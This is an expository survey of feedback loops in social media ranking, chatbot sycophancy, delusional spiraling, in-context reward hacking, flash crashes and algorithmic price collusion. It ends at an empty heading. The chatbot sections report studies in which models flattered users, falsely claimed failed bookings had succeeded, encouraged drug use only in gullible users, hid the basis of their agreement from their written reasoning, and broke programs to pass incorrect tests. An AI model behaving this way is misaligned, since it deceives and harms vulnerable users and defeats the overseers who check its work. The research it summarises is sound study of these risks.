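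Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that also affect how they respond to political content. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but it cannot rule out differences in personality. The data on feeds also came from a small subset of participants. Although this explanation could account for the null result on Facebook and Instagram, the experiment did not test those platforms.

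The direction of the effect probably depends on the platform and the period. In 2023, X's algorithm promoted conservative posts to both Democrats and Republicans, and Democrats' opinions hardly changed. A shift to the left or right is not a harm in itself. The relevant finding is that a temporary change in ranking can alter what people choose to see afterwards.

### Changing the amount of hostile content

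*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed people's exposure to posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. Switching the whole algorithm on or off would have changed many other things at the same time. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which identified these posts, and the extension then moved them down or added more of them. The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it.

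Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with a control group, ratings rose by 2.11 degrees when the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, and fell by 2.48 degrees when it increased exposure. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes a small effect sound large, and the confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Less exposure also reduced anger and sadness while people were using the feed, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions.

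Engagement did not change significantly, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect would be small. But their figures don't rule out a larger one. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. The study was too small to distinguish this drop of more than a third from chance.

One study found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. A ranking algorithm could therefore increase hostility in a feed by favouring political posts, without favouring hostile posts among them. However, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm also increased hostility among political posts, so the two studies do not fully agree on how ranking increases hostility.

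Piccardi and colleagues showed that the content of a feed can affect people's feelings towards the opposing political party. They did not study the rest of the loop, in which those feelings change what people click on and the clicks are used to retrain the ranking algorithm.

### When producers adapt

A ranking also affects people who never use it, because it changes which posts are worth writing. Experiments that assign users to different feeds cannot measure this effect, since all participants receive posts from the same pool of writers.

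A simple calculation shows how much an experiment could miss. Suppose 10% of posts are angry and the ranking gives an angry post 20% more views than a calm one. Each week, writers divide their posts between the two kinds in proportion to the previous week's views. The ratio of angry to calm posts then grows by 20% a week, and after 12 weeks about half of all posts are angry.

If researchers now move some users to a chronological feed, after 12 weeks of ranking, about 50% of the posts in that feed will be angry, compared with about 54% in the ranked feed. They will measure an effect of four percentage points. But if the platform had never ranked posts, the share would still be 10%. The experiment misses most of the effect because the ranking has already changed which posts are available in both feeds.

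Real writers care about more than views, so the calculation exaggerates the speed and probably the extent of the change, but the incentive exists. Gauthier and colleagues found that news organizations supplied 27% of the posts in X's chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. A news organization that wanted more readers on X therefore had a reason to write more like an activist. Milli and colleagues suggest that engagement ranking may have larger long-term effects than those they measured if people have learned to produce what it rewards, but neither study measured whether they had.

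### Unequal attention with very little ranking

Some of these problems might arise on any platform where people can share posts and follow one another. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated such a platform with 500 users. A language model played each user, with a profile based on a respondent to an American election survey. The simulation ran for 10,000 steps, during which users could write posts, repost other people's and follow accounts.

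Three familiar patterns emerged. About 92% of connections were between users of the same party. The most-followed 10% of users had between 75% and 80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, in stronger forms than a real platform would be likely to adopt:

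- Showing posts from unfollowed accounts in chronological order made attention much more equal but did not reduce party segregation. It also strengthened the link between extreme views and influence.
- Giving less prominence to heavily reposted content reduced inequality by a smaller amount and had no measurable effect on segregation.
- Showing more posts from the other party changed little, because users continued to engage mainly with their own side.
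- Favouring posts with signs of empathy and reasoning reduced same-party connections to about 87% and weakened the advantage of partisan users. However, it concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.
- Hiding the counts of followers and reposts, and hiding users' biographies, had little effect on any of the three patterns. Larooij and Törnberg tested these two changes separately.

They conclude that the problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization. Their design does not quite support this, because the basic version used a simple form of engagement ranking. Half of each user's feed consisted of posts from unfollowed accounts, and the simulation selected posts that had already attracted many reposts.

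Removing popularity ranking reduced inequality in follower counts from 0.83 to 0.51 on the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone has the same number of followers and 1 means that one person has them all. The most popular user had 56 followers instead of 203. Popularity ranking therefore caused much of the inequality in this simulation, but not the party segregation, which was just as strong without it.

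Language models may also exaggerate people's loyalty to their party. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) provides a limited check on this kind of simulation. It used 13,835 simulated users to test ways of increasing engagement with verified news. Adding news to feeds had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study of real people, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. That agreement covers a single intervention over 20 steps, whereas the networks in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation took thousands of steps to form.

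### How much to blame the algorithm

The simulation suggests that the ranking algorithm contributes more to some harms than to others. It also shows why a chronological feed does not remove feedback from a platform. When someone reposts a message, new people see it and some of them follow its author, so the author's next message reaches a larger audience. This loop results from users' own choices and can occur without a ranking algorithm.

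On a real platform, the algorithm's influence is hard to separate from users' own choices. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm influenced whom people followed, and that those choices continued to shape their feeds after the algorithm was turned off. Blaming only the algorithm overlooks the part users play in this loop. But the accounts users follow are not independent evidence of what they wanted, because the algorithm influenced those choices.

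Courts have also considered whether companies are responsible for designs that keep people using a service. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications rather than on what users had posted. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, the lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

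The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta's share was $2.1 million and YouTube's $900,000. The case included a claim that the companies had failed to warn of the risks of using their platforms, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). In June a California judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The finding concerns the design of the services and the harm to one user. It does not establish that engagement ranking changed her tastes, or that a feedback loop caused the harm.

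## Chatbots and their users' approval

A recommendation system selects from what other people have made, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for the person using it. Chatbots tend towards *sycophancy*, telling users what pleases them instead of what is accurate. They agree with mistaken claims, abandon correct answers when a user objects, and flatter people.

Users' approval can shape a chatbot through two feedback loops. In the slow loop, a company collects users' ratings of replies and uses them to train the next version of the model. In the fast loop, each reply influences the user's next message, which influences the model's next reply. The fast loop runs within a single conversation and involves no training.

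### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what changed in training. The company uses reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that rate the model's replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the data were. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

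Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3w, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds one third. Two changes that each add 0.2 to w would look safe in separate tests, but together they raise it from zero to 0.4, which is enough for training to favour flattery.

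OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The new version did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs ratings, which the new reward had also used, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial even if its advice had become worse.

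By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account of the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

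The episode is a documented case of the slow loop running once, from users' ratings to a changed model. It is less certain how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither account compares the update with a version without the new signal.

### Training repeatedly on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated many rounds of this loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they trained the model on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then used the updated model in the next round.

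Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with the model as if it were a therapist, and it learned to encourage such behaviour. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to omit the drawbacks of harmful actions that users were considering.

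At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while other users appeared independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It also did so when the background information did not call them gullible.

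The other 98% of users did not prevent this because the model could distinguish the two groups. It could gain approval from the 2% by encouraging drug use without losing any from the rest. If it had to treat everyone alike, encouraging drug use would lose it far more approval than it gained. A smaller vulnerable group provides fewer training examples, but the incentive to treat that group differently remains.

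Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage users from booking.

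These experiments show how training can affect chatbots when users give exploitable ratings, but they don't measure how many real users do so. The simulated users followed instructions about what to reward, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one setting was unrealistic because users had a good experience after choosing a harmful action. However, similar behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

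*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested a similar setting with a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Users asked about delusional ideas, for example whether new streetlights were there to watch them. The reward favoured agreement if the user trusted AI uncritically, and sensible answers if the user was sceptical. The model learned to exploit this difference through reinforcement learning, but its written reasoning rarely explained why it agreed with some users and corrected others. A developer who relied on that reasoning could therefore miss the pattern.

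### Other sources of sycophancy

User ratings are only one possible source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to track sycophancy through the training of three open models. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on example conversations and later on preferences between replies. After the example conversations, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

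One of the models, OLMo 3, became more deferential to users at some stages of training and less so at others. After text prediction alone, it abandoned correct answers under pressure in 78.4% of cases. The rate fell to 60.5% after training on the example conversations and rose to 63.8% after preference training. On a different test, which measured how often it echoed users' opinions, the largest increase came after a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

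These findings are evidence against the idea that people's preferences create most sycophancy. They don't establish what happened to GPT-4o, because Yang and colleagues studied other models and other preference data. Earlier training stages may also contain a feedback loop, since OpenAI's example replies come partly from existing models, but the study did not measure this effect.

People's preference for agreement also depends on the rater and the topic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta compared three collections of ratings. In the collection with the strongest overall preference for agreement, people chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two replies were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims,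 where agreeing is appropriate.

In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 percentage points when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, a collection from paid or recruited annotators in five countries, the less agreeable reply led by 2.3 points. Training on ratings from real users can therefore encourage unjustified agreement, even if preference data as a whole favor it only weakly.

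A developer can introduce the same pressure with an automated judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges that rewarded 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. They chose these values because judges applying them were likely to favour sycophancy. The trained models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models whose judges rewarded the opposite values. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps and was still growing after 1,000. With 20 randomly chosen values, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

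### How agreement can strengthen a false belief

A user can also become trapped in a false belief during a conversation with a model that never changes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show this for a perfectly rational user, who changes her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence seems to justify. She begins unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe, and each round has four steps:

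1. The user voices an opinion, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting safety and a 40% chance of supporting danger.
3. The chatbot mentions a fact. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, while a sycophantic reply selects or invents one that supports what the user has just said.
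4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

Each reply multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Starting from 50%, the user's belief in danger rises to 60% after one reply that suggests danger, 69% after a second, and 77% after a third. It reaches 99% once she has received 12 more replies suggesting danger than suggesting safety. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

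The loop amplifies her belief because a more confident user voices the false view more often, and a sycophantic chatbot then supports it more often. Let q be her belief in the false view and π the share of replies that are sycophantic. The chance that the next reply supports the false view is

πq + 0.4(1 − π)

This is above one half when q is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/π. If half the replies are sycophantic, the tipping point is 60%, so a single misleading reply can bring her to that point. If fewer than one reply in six is sycophantic, there is no tipping point, but her belief returns to the truth more slowly than it would with an impartial chatbot.

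The table applies these rules to conversations with no time limit. The user starts at 50% and always assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

| Chatbot | Tipping point | Chance of reaching 99% belief in the false view |
|---|---|---|
| Always impartial | None | 0.8% |
| Invents facts at random in half its replies | None | 9% |
| Sycophantic in half its replies, may invent facts | 60% | 31% |
| Always sycophantic, may invent facts | 50% | 50% |
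| Always sycophantic, reports only true facts | 71% | 15% |

Comparing the second and third rows shows the effect of feedback separately from that of bad information. Both chatbots disregard the truth in half their replies, but only the sycophantic one reacts to the user's opinion, which raises the risk from 9% to 31%. In simulations of 100 rounds, Chandra and colleagues also found that sycophancy was always more dangerous than random invention to a user who trusted the chatbot.

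A chatbot that reports only true facts can still mislead a user by choosing which ones to report. Even though vaccines are safe, when two facts are available, at least one suggests that vaccines are dangerous 64% of the time. A user who is already fairly sure that vaccines are dangerous will therefore mostly hear true facts that support the wrong conclusion.

Warning users about sycophancy also helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies. This knowledge greatly reduced her risk, but when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the risk fell because heavy sycophancy was easier to notice. She was at greater risk from selected true facts than from invented ones, probably because selection is harder to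 detect.

The model leaves out friends, doctors and other sources that might correct the user. It also assumes she initially sees a 50% chance that she lives in a false universe, and few people are that undecided. When half the replies are sycophantic, lowering her starting point to about 12% reduces the risk from 31% to about 0.4%. This suggests that chatbots are much more dangerous to people who already have serious suspicions, although real beliefs do not follow such exact rules.

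### Conversations with people and simulated people

Chandra and colleagues cite two cases from the press that fit this account. Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The transcripts show that both men eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

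Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, attribute such cases to biases in both the user and the chatbot. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people reinforce each other's delusion. People give more weight to evidence that fits their beliefs, and they may trust a fluent, sympathetic chatbot as an independent source. The chatbot adapts its replies to the beliefs users express, because their earlier messages remain in the conversation. A lonely user may come to prefer the chatbot to other people, and then has fewer chances to hear a different view.

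Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one of which played a user, to test whether a chatbot and its user could influence each other. The user began by asking whether coworkers had deliberately left them out of lunch. A third copy rated each message for paranoia. More paranoia in the user's message predicted more in the chatbot's reply (coefficient 0.450), and the chatbot's paranoia predicted the user's (0.374).

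Multiplying the coefficients gives 0.17, so a rise in the user's paranoia returns through the chatbot at about a sixth of its original size. The effect would fade unless both sides also carried over much of their paranoia from earlier messages. The experiment supports mutual influence, but these two coefficients alone do not establish runaway growth. Dohnány and colleagues also assigned personas to the chatbot, some of them paranoid, and no humans took part.

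Experiments with people also suggest that AI systems can influence their users. Dohnány and colleagues cite work by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in which interacting with biased AI systems other than chatbots changed people's own judgements. They also cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced users' moods. Neither result shows that a chatbot can cause a lasting delusion.

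Newer chatbots differ greatly in how readily they agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to invite unjustified agreement. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the user raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

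A stored profile could extend the fast loop beyond one conversation, because what the user says today would influence replies next week. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used fixed, artificial profiles, so they measured only one part of this longer loop, the profile's effect on replies. They found that the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. People with a fixed false belief may therefore be the least likely to receive a correction.

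### How common the harm is and what causes it

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often chatbots cause or worsen delusions. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, and they cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These counts include only cases that someone reported. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard told Neuroscience News that the cases his team found in electronic health records were only the "tip of the iceberg". His team also found that some patients used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

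Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports on a study from a large medical centre where 61% of identified cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Such patients may be especially vulnerable, but establishing this would also require knowing how many of the centre's other patients were in a first episode and how many used chatbots.

Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, describes an analysis of conversation records in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the analysis concerned delusional users, it provides little evidence about the risk to an average user.

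A chatbot might push someone towards a delusion, or a developing illness might lead someone to spend all night talking to a chatbot. Isolation could contribute to both the delusion and the chatbot use. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who described 12 patients admitted with severe psychotic symptoms, thinks that AI speeds up and intensifies psychosis without causing it. Many of the patients had other risk factors, such as earlier mental illness or drug use, according to Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*.

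In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Hamilton Morrin describes other cases in which people had clear delusions but not the hallucinations or disordered thinking expected in a chronic disorder such as schizophrenia. This is consistent with the chatbot having played a stronger role, but doesn't prove that it did.

Causation can run in both directions at once in a feedback loop, so an illness may start the process and the chatbot may still make it worse. Case reports and health records cannot show how the same person would have fared without the chatbot's responses, and Østergaard's team did not establish a direct causal link. The evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause new ones.

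### Chasing a score without retraining

A fast feedback loop can also form when a model sees the results of its earlier attempts while working on a task. *In-context reward hacking* occurs when the model uses this feedback to improve a score at the expense of the real goal, without any change to its parameters. The term comes from Pan and colleagues (2024).

Suppose a company asks a model to write posts that attract as many replies as possible. The conversation history shows that the model's angriest post got the most replies, so the model makes the next one angrier. If that post does even better, the history then contains stronger evidence that anger attracts replies, and the next post is angrier still. Replies are a proxy for successful communication, much like clicks in engagement ranking, but here the drift can happen in one afternoon. Clearing the history would remove the evidence, whereas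 a retrained model would keep what it had learned.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that repeatedly keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to make rare exploits of a scorer's errors common, even if the model has no strategy. Suppose 1% of drafts exploit an error and therefore always get the highest score. If the system writes ten drafts and keeps the best, the winner has a 10% chance of exploiting the error. If it repeats this for ten rounds, carrying the best draft forward each time, the chance rises to 63%.

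A model can also score its own drafts. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes how such a model may exploit its own scoring criteria, so that its scores rise while its work moves away from the goal.

*COBALT* (2026) tested in-context reward hacking on programming tasks by giving models incorrect test cases. The models could revise their programs after seeing the test results but could not change the tests, so they could pass an incorrect test only by making the program wrong. Even the latest models in the study did this a considerable number of times. This form of the problem is easier to measure than flattery of users, because a programmer can compare the result with the original specification.

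## Trading and pricing algorithms that react to one another

In many markets, a program's environment consists largely of other programs, which react to its prices and trades as it reacts to theirs. Programs that are each sound alone can therefore cause harm together, as the two booksellers' pricing programs did. A developer can't find this kind of harm by testing a program alone, because the harm depends on which other programs it interacts with.

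### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), no news explained the fall. Staff of two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it. Their findings, published that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, start with the market for E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each E-mini was worth about $55,000 that day.

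A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume is a reasonable precaution for a large seller, since a busy market can usually absorb more than a quiet one. But volume doesn't measure how many traders want to buy contracts and keep them.

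| Eastern time | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The sell program starts |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, as prices fall rapidly |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
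| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise |
| 3:08 | Prices are nearly back to their level before the fall |

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, were among the first to buy the contracts the fund was selling. They keep only small holdings, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. This repeated trading raised volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary on the official findings, attributes the crash to this amplifying loop.

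A simple calculation shows how strong the loop could be. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands h times within a minute, counting the first sale, and all other trading adds a constant volume B. Volume then follows

V(t+1) = B + 0.09h V(t)

The gain is 0.09h. Volume settles at 1.8B if h is 5 and at 10B if h is 10. If h is above 11, volume and selling both grow without limit. The calculation leaves out traders' responses to price, which probably mattered at least as much.

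The fall spread to individual shares, where stop-loss orders created a second loop. Many small investors had placed these orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, and each sale could push the price down to the next investor's level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

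The five-second pause was triggered by an exchange safeguard designed to prevent cascades of stop-loss orders. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. The sell program therefore had no new volume to respond to, and buyers had time to return.

### How much the sell program mattered

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), responded the next day with figures that make the program look much less important. The program's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume. It accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it did more than half of its selling while prices were rising.

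The program's share of trading volume understates its effect on the market. A trader who buys a contract and resells it seconds later adds to volume without relieving the selling pressure, which is also why volume was a poor guide for the program itself. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues that used records of every E-mini trade, found that the combined net holdings of high-frequency traders and similar intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The program had sold about 35,000 by the time trading paused, so other buyers had to take most of them.

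The timing of the sales is harder to explain away, because the program apparently sold faster while prices were recovering. CME Group puts the whole sale at about twenty minutes, which implies roughly 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause and about 6,000 a minute afterwards. Heavy selling was evidently not enough to push prices down once buyers had returned.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling was related to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days, so any part these programs played in the crash was not due to a malfunction.

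The American government later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he did not intend to carry out. Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that he caused it, because orders so far from the current price had little or no relation to later price movements. They find the official explanation consistent with the data, but in work they call preliminary, they also found that reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 were arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could no longer trust their data, in which case the label may have helped to end the crash. Alternatively, frantic trading may simply have slowed the reports.

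In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the economist Bart Yueshen describes research with Albert Menkveld that points to another link in the chain of events. Traders normally keep prices in different markets together by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one, but this trading broke down before the crash. Yueshen estimates that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling too cheaply, and he regards it as a victim. He thinks the true cause of the crash is still not understood.

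The sell program remains the best-documented trigger, but the damage also depended on what the other traders were doing. The same program sold much faster a few minutes later without causing a second crash.

### How pricing programs learn not to compete

Interaction between algorithms can also keep prices stable but too high. Firms *collude* when they keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding one another for high prices and punishing price cuts. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn to do this by trial and error, without being instructed to collude or communicating except through their prices.

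In the basic simulation, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm considered only its profit in the current period, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. Each firm's program chooses from 15 prices and remembers only the last price that each firm charged. There are 225 such pairs of prices, so the program keeps a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. The estimate Q(s, a) is the total profit, now and later, that it expects from charging price a after the pair of prices s. After each period it updates one entry:

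new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best Q(s′)]

The learning rate α (0.15 in the main experiment) determines how far one result moves the estimate, and δ (0.95) is the weight given to the future. The new pair of prices, s′, includes the rival's latest price, which the rival chose in response to earlier prices. Each program therefore learns about an environment that its own behaviour helps to create.

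At first the programs choose prices at random, and they gradually shift to the price with the highest estimate. The share of random choices falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and to 2% after a million. The random choices include many price cuts, so each program collects evidence about what happens after a cut.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period and watched what happened. Where both had been charging 1.78, the rival answered any cut by dropping to about 1.54. The first program also kept its price low in that period, as if it expected the response. The paper's demand formula implies roughly these profits for a cut to 1.58:

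| | Before the cut | Period of the cut | Next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Both 1.78 | 1.58 and 1.78 | Both about 1.55 |
| Profit of the program that cuts | 0.323 | 0.355 | 0.254 |
| Profit of its rival | 0.323 | 0.214 | 0.254 |

The program that cuts its price gains 0.032 immediately and loses 0.069 one period later. Prices then recover, usually within five to seven periods, and the program has lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profit. Price cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

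Across many settings, the pricing programs earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist could have made. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to a price cut by the other, nearly all of this extra profit disappeared. The high prices therefore meet the test for harm from a feedback loop, because they depend on the rival's price feeding back as an input.

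### Slow learning and simple markets

The most obvious objection is that the programs learn slowly. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 19 months at one price change a minute and more than 2,300 years at one a day. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale remains an open issue. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that competitors may be able to exploit such programs.

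The simulated market was also simple, with two identical firms and constant demand. Adding firms or varying demand weakened collusion but did not end it. The algorithms' share of the possible extra profit fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. Random changes in demand reduced the two-firm share to between 70% and 80%.

Prices can also be high because the programs have failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which programs without memory, which had no means of punishing rivals, kept prices even higher than programs with memory. A firm would probably replace software that missed chances to make money. Calvano and colleagues used forced price cuts to rule out a failure to learn for most of their own results, but an outsider can rarely run such a test on a real market.

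### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. The study had no data on which stations used the software, so it inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Because stations that choose to adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, the study used adoption decisions at a brand's headquarters to isolate the effect on individual stations.

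Margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by 30% if all the stations adopted pricing algorithms, according to MSI (2024), a marketing research institute that hosted a talk by one of the economists, Daniel Ershov. The percentage rise in price is much smaller. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, drivers would pay 2.4 cents more per litre.

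Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, although software that merely predicted demand better should have raised them there too. This suggests that the increase elsewhere came from interaction between stations, but the kind of interaction is unknown because nobody observed the software itself. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have followed fixed rules with a similar effect. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) also discusses the possibility that a supplier coordinates the firms that use its software.

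### Language models as price-setters

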